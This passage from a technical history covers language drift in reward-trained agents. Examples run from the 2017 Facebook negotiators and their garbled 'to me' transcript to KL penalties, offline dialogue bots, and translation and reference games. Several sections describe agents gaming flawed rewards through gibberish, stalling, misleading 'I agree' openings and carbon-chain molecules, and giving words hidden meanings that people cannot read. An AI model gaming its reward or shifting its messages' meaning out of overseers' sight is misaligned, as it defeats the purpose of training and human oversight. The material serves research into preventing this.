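| Supervised, with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward-trained, with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The reward-trained agent easily beat the supervised agent it had practised against, but it lost to people and scored less against them than the supervised agent did. It reached fewer deals with people, though the deals it did reach were worth slightly more (6.4 points, against 6.2 for the supervised agent). The goal-driven agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The supervised agent usually gave in to this, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

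The meaning of some phrases also drifted slightly. The reward-trained agent with rollouts sometimes opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which its human partners found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model used "I agree" to get an offer accepted because, in the human dialogues, the phrase usually comes at the end, when partners rarely keep bargaining.

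### "Balls have zero to me"

The dialogues printed in the paper are in English. The exchange that made the research famous appeared in The Atlantic on 20 June 2017, six days after Facebook's announcement, and Nextgov reprinted the article as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). An agent called Bob opens with "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops. Alice replies "balls have zero", then "to me" eight times and a final "to". Bob writes "you i everything else", and Alice answers "balls have a ball", followed by "to me" seven times. The exchange continues in this way for twelve messages.

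Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, later told the fact-checking site Snopes that "in some initial experiments" the researchers had rewarded the agents only for reaching their goal, not for good English. After thousands of conversations with each other, the agents were using words in ways that people wouldn't. The transcript evidently comes from those early runs, whereas the agents in the table above had both remedies.

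BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced how the story spread. On 14 July a Fast Company website printed two lines of the exchange, with Bob's line altered to "I can can I I everything else". The website Inquisitr ran the story on 29 July, Tech Times followed the next day, and a news agency passed it on to the Indian press. By 1 August several outlets were reporting that Facebook had shut the system down because the programs had invented a language.

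"There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," Lewis told Snopes. The researchers had stopped those particular experiments and changed the training because they wanted programs that could talk to people. Dhruv Batra, a co-author of the paper, wrote in a Facebook post quoted by Netimperative that if this counted as shutting down AI, every researcher did so each time they stopped a job on a machine. In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a company spokesperson gave a similar reason for the change, saying that the private language "wasn't what they set out to investigate".

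The dates also contradict the story that the researchers shut the program down in alarm. The draft released in mid-June, six weeks before the headlines, already described the frozen partner and the supervised updates. Even The Register, which ridiculed the panic, wrote that the researchers had fixed a software bug. But by Lewis's account, the program had worked as written, and the reward didn't depend on using English.

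### Did the repetitions encode numbers?

Many retellings treat the repeated words as a code for quantities. This idea seems to come from Batra's interview with Fast Company, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook Pulls the Plug as Two AIs Invent Their Own Language*. Batra said that agents invent codewords, and gave the example of saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. This was only an illustration, and no such message appears in the transcript. Batra also said that nobody is bilingual in AI and human languages.

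Nine years later, in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, Kahn (2026) presented the illustration as a translation. Kahn renders a message like "i i can i i i everything else" as "I'll have three, and you have everything else", and gives no evidence for this reading. Marketing-Interactive reported a different guess, that the agent seemed more persuasive the more often it wrote "to me".

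None of these accounts reports a measurement, although a test would have been easy. The researchers could have counted the repetitions in a few thousand games and compared the counts with the final splits. A better test would have been to delete one "i" from a message and check whether the partner agent interpreted the deal differently.

Alice's messages in the transcript are evidence against the simplest version of the claim. A pool never holds more than seven items, yet "to me" appears eight times in each of her four messages about zero balls. It appears seven times in both messages about one ball, so the count falls as the number of balls rises, whereas a tally would increase. Bob's messages fit the idea better, since the number of times "i" occurs varies between one and five. But The Atlantic printed the exchange without the pool, the values or the outcome, so these counts can't be compared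 with what was being negotiated.

A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this one sometimes ended in successful deals, but this is weak evidence that the agents were using a code. Both agents see the same pool of items, so they could reach matching statements through a fixed habit, such as one agent always taking the hats, without using the messages.

The repetition may also have been a loop with no content. In the Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, the linguist Mark Liberman found the text strikingly similar to Google Translate's output at the time for nonsense input. He thought it probably wasn't like a human language, but that there was too little information to tell. Lewis said the agents had a simple language "in some sense". The form of the text had clearly drifted, but it is unknown whether the words had also acquired new meanings.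 Researchers measured drift of meaning under controlled conditions only later, with other agents.

### Keeping the reward away from the wording

In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) designed an agent so that reward training could not change its wording. Hand-written rules reduce each incoming message to a dialogue act, such as a proposal of $150. A small network called the manager then chooses an act for the reply. A generator looks up sentences that people wrote for that kind of act in a similar context, picks one and fills in the details. The reward changes only the manager, which chooses among fewer than ten kinds of act. Training can't push the agent towards "i i can i i i", because every sentence comes from a human dialogue.

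He He and colleagues compared this agent with one that generates its own words. They tested both on the division game and on a new task, based on 6,682 human dialogues they collected, in which a buyer and a seller haggle over goods advertised on Craigslist. They tried three rewards: the agent's own gain, an equal outcome for both sides, and the length of the conversation. Online workers then chatted with the agents and rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well their partner had shown reasonable human behaviour. Human partners averaged 4.3 in haggling and 4.6 in the division game.

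| Training | Haggling, own words | Haggling, dialogue acts | Division game, own words | Division game, dialogue acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Reward for own gain | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Reward for equal outcome | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Reward for length | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

In haggling, the agents that generated their own words repeated a few sentences. Three sentences made up 81.6% of the messages from the agent rewarded for its own gain, and all of the messages from the other two. In the division game, all three agents typically settled on an offer and repeated a line such as "i need the ball." The agent rewarded for equal outcomes avoided a low rating in that game because most of its offers were reasonable and its partners accepted them immediately.

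This result also helps separate the effects of Lewis and colleagues' two remedies. For the division game, He and colleagues used the same code for the word-generating agents, with a frozen partner but no supervised updates. The frozen partner alone did not prevent the collapse, so the supervised updates probably did much to prevent it in the 2017 system. He and colleagues did not run a version with those updates, so this conclusion rests on two studies with different raters.

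The agents also collapsed differently from Bob and Alice, mostly repeating recognisable English with slips such as "it's in good condition condition." One would expect this from training against a frozen partner, which responds to English phrases but does not penalise repetition.

Dialogue acts kept the wording intact, but reward training still distorted the bargaining. The haggling agent rewarded for its own gain learned to name a price and refuse to move, and it reached a deal with people in 22% of conversations, compared with 84% before reward training. It had practised against a model that often gave in after a few rounds of insistence, whereas people got annoyed. The agent rewarded for longer conversations learned to stall by asking questions, which made up 42.4% of its messages as a buyer, compared with 30.2% for the other models.

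With this protection, the agent can only reuse sentences that people have already written, and someone has to write new rules for each task. That is workable for haggling over a used television, where most messages are greetings, questions or offers, but a summarizer has to write about events that no stored sentence describes.

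## 2016 to 2019: a penalty for departing from the pretrained model

While a frozen partner or a set of human sentences protects language by limiting what the reward can change, a KL penalty allows any word to change but subtracts from the reward for each departure from the reference model. A group at Google Brain and several universities first applied the penalty to neural sequence generators in late 2016, in a system that composed melodies. They took the idea from control theory, where it had been used to make equations easier to solve.

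### A price for steering

Control theory studies how to steer a system, such as a robot arm, at the lowest total cost. Finding the best controls usually means comparing all the available actions in every state, which is slow for large systems. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) describes a class of problems that can be solved without this comparison. Without control, the system moves between states with certain probabilities. The controller can change these probabilities almost freely, at a cost equal to the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones.

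With this cost, a formula gives the best controls. It multiplies the old probability of each move by the exponential of minus the future cost, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Todorov tested the method on shortest paths and small grid worlds.

In this scheme, a move with zero probability before steering still has zero probability afterward, whatever the size of the penalty. That guarantee doesn't carry over to text, because a neural language model gives every word at least a tiny probability.

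*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) applied the same cost to whole sequences of states, the form needed for text generation. In one example, the controller has to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions. The best solution moves the first block left or right with equal probability, since both routes are equally good. Without the KL cost, a controller that always went left would do just as well.

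In *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010) penalised divergence from a reference policy, which they replaced after each round with the policy that round produced. They proved that the expected cost never rises from one round to the next. But a reference that moves with the policy only slows drift, much as PPO's limit on each update does. Limiting the total distance the policy drifts requires a fixed reference.

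### The penalised objective

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network throughout training and penalised divergence from it. In the notation used for text generators today, the policy maximises

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

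where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$, or beta, sets the strength of the penalty. Sequence Tutor divides the reward by a constant $c$ instead of multiplying the divergence by beta. The best policy is the same either way, so $c$ plays the part of beta.

Because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, the penalty splits into one charge per word:

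$$\text{charge}_t = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

Suppose the policy gives a word probability 0.80, the reference model gives it 0.01, and beta is 0.1. Each time the policy writes the word, it loses $0.1 \times \ln 80$, or about 0.44 points of reward. The penalty can also be negative. If the policy writes a word to which it gives probability 0.10 and the reference model gives 0.90, it gains about 0.22 points. Averaged over everything the policy might write, the penalty equals beta times a KL divergence, so it is never negative.

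### Which policy does the penalty favour?

The objective has an exact solution, which is easiest to see for a single prompt. Leaving $x$ out of the notation and writing the averages as sums over all possible texts gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since $R(y) = \beta \ln e^{R(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\, \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

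The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to one. Dividing by its sum makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ into the previous line gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a negative KL divergence, so it reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy therefore gives each text its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, with the results rescaled to sum to 1. When $\beta$ is very large, this policy is almost identical to the reference model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the texts with the highest reward, which is the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe.

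Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the best policy as the posterior. On this reading, training can go wrong in two distinct ways. The target distribution $\pi^*$ may favour bad text, or training may fail to reach the target.

### When gibberish wins

Imagine a prompt with two possible answers. A coherent sentence has probability $10^{-6}$ under the reference model and earns a reward of 2. A string of gibberish has probability $10^{-40}$, but a flaw in the reward gives it 8. Under the best policy, the ratio of their probabilities is

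$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{sentence})}{\pi^*(\text{gibberish})} = \frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-40}} \times e^{(2-8)/\beta} = 10^{34} \times e^{-6/\beta}$$

| Beta | Factor from the reward, $e^{-6/\beta}$ | Likelier text under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about $10^{-2.6}$ | The sentence, by about $10^{31}$ |
| 0.1 | about $10^{-26}$ | The sentence, by about $10^{8}$ |
| 0.077 | about $10^{-34}$ | Nearly level |
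| 0.05 | about $10^{-52}$ | The gibberish, by about $10^{18}$ |

The switch comes where the extra reward equals the extra penalty. The gibberish earns 6 points more than the sentence but is less probable by a factor of $10^{34}$, or 78.3 nats. At a beta of 0.1, that difference adds a penalty of 7.8 points, which is more than the gibberish gains. At 0.05 the added penalty is only 3.9 points, so the gibberish scores higher overall. The penalty discourages odd text without ruling it out, and a large enough flaw in the reward will outweigh it.

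A safe value of beta therefore depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving beta.

The lead of $10^8$ also offers less protection than it seems to, because it compares one sentence with one string. A hundred million gibberish strings, each with the same probability and reward as that one, would together be about as likely as the sentence. There are vastly more possible strings than that, so a systematic flaw in the reward could easily give a hundred million of them a high score.

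Training can also fail to find the policy that maximizes the objective, which is helpful when that policy writes gibberish. Training reinforces only what the policy samples, so it can reach a string with probability $10^{-40}$ only through intermediate texts that turn up in a batch and score well. A trained model may therefore write clean English even though beta was too small to make that the best policy, so the absence of gibberish is weak evidence that the penalty prevented it.

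### Why not just reward probable text?

A simpler way to use the reference model is to add its log-probability to the reward. The dialogue agents that Li and colleagues trained in 2016 had a term of this kind. The KL penalty contains the same term and one more:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big] + H(\pi)$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, the average of $-\log \pi(y)$, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many texts. Suppose three possible next words earn the same reward, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If training adds only the reference model's log-probability to the reward, the best policy writes the first word every time. With the KL penalty, the best policy is the reference model, which still writes the other two words 9% and 1% of the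 time.

Rawlik and colleagues proved a result relating the two. A policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation has zero entropy, so its KL term is minus the log-probability of its choices under the reference.

The entropy term preserves variety only among texts with similar rewards. With a beta of 0.1, the second word becomes as likely as the first when its reward is just 0.23 points higher. If its reward is half a point higher than that of both other words, its probability is about 94%.

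### Melodies

Sequence Tutor started from a recurrent network trained to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. At each step, the network chose one of 38 actions. Of the notes it generated, 63.3% belonged to excessively repeated runs. The reward came from rules in a composition textbook, such as staying in key, resolving large leaps and using motifs (short recurring figures). Each excessively repeated note lowered the reward by 100 points.

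Jaques and colleagues used Q-learning rather than a policy gradient. In Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward after each possible note. They compared three versions. One added the reference model's log-probability to the reward, while the other two, Ψ-learning and G-learning, implemented the full KL penalty. The G-learning network learned only a correction, which the program combined with the reference model's probabilities at every step.

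| Measure | Before reward training | Log-probability reward | KL penalty, Ψ-learning | KL penalty, G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

The changes are consistent with a trade-off between reward and probability under the pretrained network. With $c$ set to 0.5, a loss of 100 points is equivalent to 200 nats, enough to outweigh almost any difference in the pretrained network's log-probabilities. A melody with a single highest note earned only 3 points, and the share of such melodies did not rise in any version.

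A fourth model was trained on the music rules alone, with nothing to keep it close to the pretrained network. The average log-probability of its notes under that network fell to −3.65, equivalent to a probability of about 0.026, or one in 38. The other three models, which were kept close to it, stayed higher throughout three million training steps. Jaques and colleagues call the fourth model essentially random by the pretrained network's standards. Random notes would have scored lower, though, unless the pretrained network considered all 38 actions equally likely, because very improbable notes sharply reduce the average log-probability. The fourth model had lost most of what it had learned from the data, but perhaps not everything.

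The anchored models were trained partly to produce melodies with a high log-probability, so a high score on that measure doesn't show that they wrote better music. To test whether they did, the researchers asked online listeners to compare pairs of melodies and collected 192 ratings. The listeners clearly preferred all three anchored models to the pretrained network. They also preferred the log-probability and Ψ-learning versions to G-learning, although the G-learning melodies were the most probable under the pretrained network. That network overuses repeated notes, so staying close to it has drawbacks as well as benefits.

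The listeners did not hear the model trained on the rules alone, so the study doesn't show whether anchoring improved the sound. It also provides little evidence about the effect of the entropy term. The log-probability version should in theory settle on one note in each situation, but the researchers sampled its notes, choosing higher-valued ones more often. This restored some variety, and listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those from Ψ-learning.

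### Molecules

The second experiment used strings that represent molecules. In this notation, "C" is a carbon atom, "N" is a nitrogen atom, and amphetamine is "CC(N)Cc1ccccc1". Only about a third of the strings from the pretrained network described a valid molecule. The reward favoured validity, ease of synthesis, a high logP (a measure of how a substance divides between water and the alcohol octanol) and a high general score for drug-likeness.

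The model produced strings that scored well but were useless as drugs. It could write "N" over and over, or a long chain "CCCCC…", which has an unrealistically high logP. Jaques and colleagues added penalties by hand for strings shorter, and runs of carbon longer, than any in the training data. They do not report whether the KL penalty was on when the model produced these strings.

| Measure | Before reward training | With reward and KL penalty |
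|---|---|---|
| Valid molecules | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| Mean logP | 2.07 | 4.21 |
| Mean synthesis penalty (closer to zero is better) | −2.77 | −1.79 |
| Mean drug-likeness | 0.678 | 0.417 |

Drug-likeness fell by more than a third even though it was part of the reward. The trained model tended to write simple molecules with many carbon atoms, which are more often valid, easier to make and higher in logP. Carbon was also very common in the training data, so the KL penalty for writing it was small. If the reference model gives another "C" a probability of 0.7, a policy that always writes "C" there diverges by 0.36 nats per character, compared with 4.6 nats for always writing a character that the reference model gives a probability of 0.01.

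This failure differs from the gibberish example, where the text was improbable and the penalty was too small. Here the model exploits the reward by generating carbon chains, whose characters already have high probability under the reference model, so raising beta would reduce this behaviour only slowly. The equivalent in text would be a bland or repetitive reply.

### Dialogue learned from recorded reactions

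Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the penalty to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They put more than 40 chatbots online, recorded 14,232 exchanges with people, and used the recordings to train new bots. The reward came from signs of how the conversation was going, such as positive sentiment or laughter in the person's reply. The new bots chose from a vocabulary of 20,000 words and did not talk to anyone during training.

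Learning from a fixed set of recordings adds another cause of strange text. The network has to estimate the future reward of words that never occur in the recordings, and these estimates can be badly wrong. Q-learning then builds on the word with the highest estimate, which is often one the network overrates. In online training, such as the GPT-2 experiments of the same year, the policy would write the strange message and receive an actual score for it, but a fixed set of recordings offers no such correction. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, the 2020 follow-up by Jaques, Shen and colleagues, calls this extrapolation error. The KL penalty reduces it by keeping the policy near realistic language, about which the recordings provide some information.

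In a sample from the 2020 paper, a bot trained without the penalty answered a user's greeting with "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting. how do you work for you…" One of the rewards gave half a point each for a question word and a question mark, and this bot asked only questions, in messages of the maximum length. A bot trained with the penalty replied "hey, i hope you have a great day and i wish you the best." It still repeated itself in its next message: "so, i'm so excited, and i'm so excited to meet new people".

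People chatted with each bot and rated it from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a maximum total of 35. The 2019 paper reported scores only for the reward-trained bots. The 2020 paper gave the score of the language model before reward training in an appendix, and its main experiment repeated the comparison with a simpler language model and 80 new raters.

| Bot | Fluency, first experiment | Total, first experiment | Fluency, second experiment | Total, second experiment |
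|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 4.34 | 18.59 | 3.83 | 16.03 |
| Reward only | 2.36 | 11.91 | 2.85 | 8.70 |
| Reward only, cautious estimates | 2.46 | 11.07 | 2.15 | 9.38 |
| KL penalty, Q-learning | 3.24 | 13.98 | 2.88 | 12.18 |
| KL penalty, Ψ-learning | 3.73 | 14.67 | 2.73 | 11.30 |

The "cautious" bot takes the lowest of five estimates of future reward to counter the tendency to overrate unfamiliar words. The total of 11.91 is probably a misprint, since its five component ratings add up to 10.92.

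The penalty raised the total by two to four points in both experiments, but its effect on fluency was less consistent. In the first, fluency rose from 2.36 to as much as 3.73, well outside the margins of error. In the second, fluency was 2.85 without the penalty and at most 2.88 with it, and most of the improvement was in diversity and relatedness. Diversity rose from 1.15, almost the lowest possible rating, to 2.65.

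Every reward-trained bot still received a lower total rating than the language model it started from, although the penalty narrowed the gap. In the second experiment, the bots with the penalty drew more laughter and positive sentiment from people than the original bot did, so reward training achieved some of its narrower aims. Jaques and colleagues suggest that, with so little data, the bots settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in the recordings.

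They also tried drawing candidate words from the reference model and picking the one with the highest estimated reward. Although every candidate came from a model of normal language, this bot had the lowest fluency in both experiments, at 1.87 and 1.49. Their explanation is that the network estimating the rewards had drifted away from the reference model, so its estimates for ordinary words were unreliable. In the bots with the KL penalty, the reference model shaped the estimates themselves.

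The 2020 paper also compared rewards with the penalty in place. In the second experiment, the Ψ-learning bot in the table used a weighted mix of eight rewards and scored 2.73 for fluency. Eight other bots used the same method with a single reward each, and all scored higher for fluency, from 3.20 to 3.78. Their total scores ranged from 12.05, for a bot rewarded for its own positive sentiment, to 15.48, for one rewarded for avoiding repetition, a gap about as large as the improvement from adding the penalty.

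## 2019 to 2021: fluent messages that lose their meaning

Ratings and overlap scores can show that a program's language has got worse, but they are poor measures of whether its words still mean what people take them to mean. The 2017 bargaining game did not settle that question, and a bargaining message has no correct version to compare it with. From 2019, several groups trained agents on tasks where researchers know what each message should convey. In their experiments, messages could stay readable while their meaning changed.

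### French to German by way of English

Lee and colleagues built a translation game for two agents. The first reads a French sentence and writes an English message. The second reads only that message and writes a German translation. The first agent's reward is the log-probability that the second assigns to a human-written German translation, so good English increases the reward only if it helps the second agent. The second agent learns by supervised training to produce the human-written translation from whatever message it receives. As in the bargaining game, the two agents can settle on a private code.

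Both agents were recurrent networks with 256 hidden units that had learned translation from transcripts of TED talks. The game used captions of about 30,000 photographs, each available in French, English and German. Training in the game used only the French and German captions, and the researchers scored the messages against the English ones with BLEU. Drift could be measured directly because each message was meant to translate a French caption that already had a human-written English version.

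Lee and colleagues tried two additions to the reward. The first was the log-probability of the message $m$ under a separately trained model of English:

$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid m) + \beta_{\mathrm{LM}} \log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(m)$$

Here $p_B$ is the second agent's probability and $\beta_{\mathrm{LM}}$ weights the addition. The second addition was a score from a network that matches captions to photographs. The score is higher when the message fits the photograph that the French sentence describes. The paper calls this visual grounding.

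| Training | English messages, BLEU | German translations, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward and grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward and language model (Wikipedia) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward and language model (photo captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Task reward, language model (Wikipedia) and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
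| Task reward, language model (photo captions) and grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Plain policy-gradient training on the task reward cut the English score by more than half. Training only the second agent, with the first one frozen, achieved about three quarters of the improvement in German without this loss.

The language-model reward recovered much of the lost English. The German also improved, perhaps because the second agent had learned to translate from English and could make better use of readable English.

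Adding grounding to the language-model reward raised the English score by another one to two points. That gain is not large compared with the variation between training runs, where the standard deviation was as high as 1.9 points. A significance test favoured grounding, but it compared sentences from only one run of each version, so it doesn't account for that variation. The word-by-word results are more informative.

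### What the language model protected

On a separate set of TED talks, Lee and colleagues checked how often a message contained the same word as the human English, by part of speech:

| Reward | "to" | Determiners ("the", "a") | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 22% | 57% | 38% | 17% | 32% |
| Task and language model | 55% | 72% | 39% | 18% | 21% |
| Task, language model and grounding | 62% | 74% | 43% | 26% | 33% |

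The language-model reward brought back many of the small grammatical words, but nouns and verbs barely improved, and adjectives got worse. Grounding recovered some of the content words.

The agent trained on the task reward alone used common words less often than people do, which made its word distribution too flat. Its captions were also repetitive, with only 65% of their tokens distinct on average, compared with 91% in the human captions. With the language-model reward, the agent instead overused the most common tokens and drew on a smaller vocabulary, 2,438 different tokens against 3,046 in the human captions. It used quotation marks especially often, which are common in text used to train language models and rare in photo captions.

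One French caption describes an old man in a black jacket. The agent trained on the task reward wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table". The second agent still translated this as an older man in a black shirt. With the language-model reward, the message became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which is nearly grammatical but omits the colour. Adding grounding as well restored the colour to the message.

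Words also acquired new meanings. One model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child". Nothing in the training data links the two words, so the agents must have formed the association during the game. The swap didn't lower the reward, because the second agent had learned to translate "punk" as *Kind*. Lee and colleagues saw such swaps mostly under the task reward, less often with the language-model reward, and not at all once they added grounding.

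The learning curves also show a difference between form and meaning. Messages from models trained with only the language-model reward were slightly more probable under a language model than messages from models also trained with grounding, but they were further from the human English.

### Copy, train, imitate, repeat

Lu and colleagues looked for a remedy that needs neither photographs nor a language model. Seeded iterated learning starts with the pretrained sender, here called the student, and its receiver, then repeats four steps:

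1. Copy the student and the receiver. The copy of the student is the teacher.
2. Train the teacher and its receiver on the task. In the translation game this took 4,000 updates.
3. Let the teacher write English messages, always choosing the most probable next word, and train the student to imitate them for 200 updates.
4. Train the student's receiver for 300 updates to interpret the student's messages. The resulting pair starts the next round.

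The idea comes from research on how languages evolve as each generation learns from the last. A learner with limited exposure picks up regular patterns more easily than isolated quirks, so a short imitation phase should pass on what the teacher learned about the task and lose some of its odd language. Consistent with this, the student's messages were more probable under a language model than its teacher's in most rounds. When the researchers stopped the procedure partway and continued with ordinary task training, the English deteriorated quickly while the German kept improving.

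Lu and colleagues replaced the policy gradient with a method that backpropagates the German loss through the chosen English words. The English still drifted, so drift isn't specific to policy gradients.

They compared their method with supervised self-play, which adds a supervised loss on human examples to the task loss. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) named this family of methods, though Lewis and colleagues had already used one for their negotiators. Lowe and colleagues found that agents learned best when they used all the human examples before practising together. Agents that first invented a code and then studied human language did worse.

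The last column of the table shows how often an image-matching network picked the right photograph out of 20 using the English message. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

| Training | German, BLEU | English, BLEU | Language-model loss (lower is more fluent) | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
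| Supervised self-play, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning produced the best German and kept the English score at its starting level. It had no fixed anchor, because it used no human text after pretraining and started each round from the previous student. Lu and colleagues also tried resetting the student to the pretrained model every round, but progress on the task soon stalled.

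According to the last two columns, seeded iterated learning made the messages more probable as English without making the photographs easier to identify. Supervised self-play with a weight of 1 made the photographs easier to identify but the messages slightly less probable as English.

Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare pairs of messages. The judges preferred seeded iterated learning to the pretrained model in 60% of cases when they could see the French sentence, and in 41% when they saw only the English. Either result could be due to chance, but the second is a reminder that a lower language-model loss does not guarantee English that people like better.

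Both remedies had weaknesses over longer training. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) reports that the English of supervised self-play suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps, and that giving the human examples more weight only postponed this. When it collapsed, the gradients of the two losses began to oppose each other, possibly because the human examples came from talks and the task used photo captions. Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its models were worse at predicting human captions. The paper then combined the two methods by adding the supervised loss to the teacher's training, while the student only imitated the teacher. This avoided the collapse and produced the highest English score, though supervised self-play remained better at predicting human text.

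### A KL penalty and a listener that learns

Lazaridou and colleagues tested a KL penalty measured against the pretrained model itself. In their game, a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener picks the scene it thinks was described. Both gain a point if the listener is right and lose one if it is wrong. The speaker first learned to write captions from human examples, and the listener learned alongside it during the game. Afterwards, people took the listener's place and made 400 judgements for each speaker.

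The table gives results for pairs of similar scenes. The second column is the log-probability of the whole message under a language model, and the third is its word overlap with the human captions, excluding common function words.

| Speaker | Log-probability of message | Word overlap | Success with its own listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | −8.63 | 0.73 | 77% | 78% |
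| Reward only | −442.00 | 0.33 | 82% | 62% |
| Reward and KL penalty | −11.75 | 0.70 | 79% | 69% |
| Reward chooses among captions | −10.18 | 0.71 | 92% | 81% |

Without the penalty, the speaker produced degenerate text such as "it is camping camping". With the penalty, it wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", a fluent sentence that misdescribes the scene. Word overlap was almost back to its original level, so the penalty had preserved a good deal of the meaning as well as the form. People still understood this speaker less often than the one that had no reward training. The researchers ran the two tests in separate sessions, so different people may have judged each speaker, but nine points is a large gap for 400 judgements each.

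Some of that loss probably came from the listener. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained the same kind of speaker with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions, people succeeded 75% of the time. The speaker also had little room to improve, because it saw only the target scene and could not tailor its description to the other one.

The last row of the table comes from a different design, in which the researchers froze the caption writer, drew 20 captions from it and used the reward to train a second network to choose one. Word meanings still shifted occasionally, as in "the tent is in the tree", where "tree" stood for the ground.

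This result matters for a KL penalty because choosing among 20 samples hardly changes the distribution. No caption can become more than 20 times as likely as in a single draw, so the KL divergence is at most $\ln 20$, about 3 nats for the entire message. A penalty weak enough to allow useful learning will usually allow a change of that size.

In another experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When training with the reward changed only the choice of caption, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When it could also change the networks both agents used to process the images, the listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

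One message, "Mike has a hat", was true of both scenes. People had to guess which scene it meant, but the trained listener chose correctly. The agents had given the sentence an extra meaning, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture. When the speaker has five captions to choose from, its KL divergence from a uniform random choice is at most $\ln 5$, or 1.6 nats, and measures of grammar or truth would not detect the change.

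### Fixed sentences, changing meanings

In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) also made bad grammar impossible. They first analysed a game small enough to solve exactly. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". An executor then presses the red or the blue button. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square.

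Let $s$ be the probability that the instructor names the correct button, and $r$ the probability that the executor presses the button named. They succeed if both follow English or if both reverse it:

$$J = sr + (1-s)(1-r)$$

The slope of $J$ with respect to $s$ is $2r - 1$, and with respect to $r$ it is $2s - 1$. If both agents follow these slopes in very small steps, then

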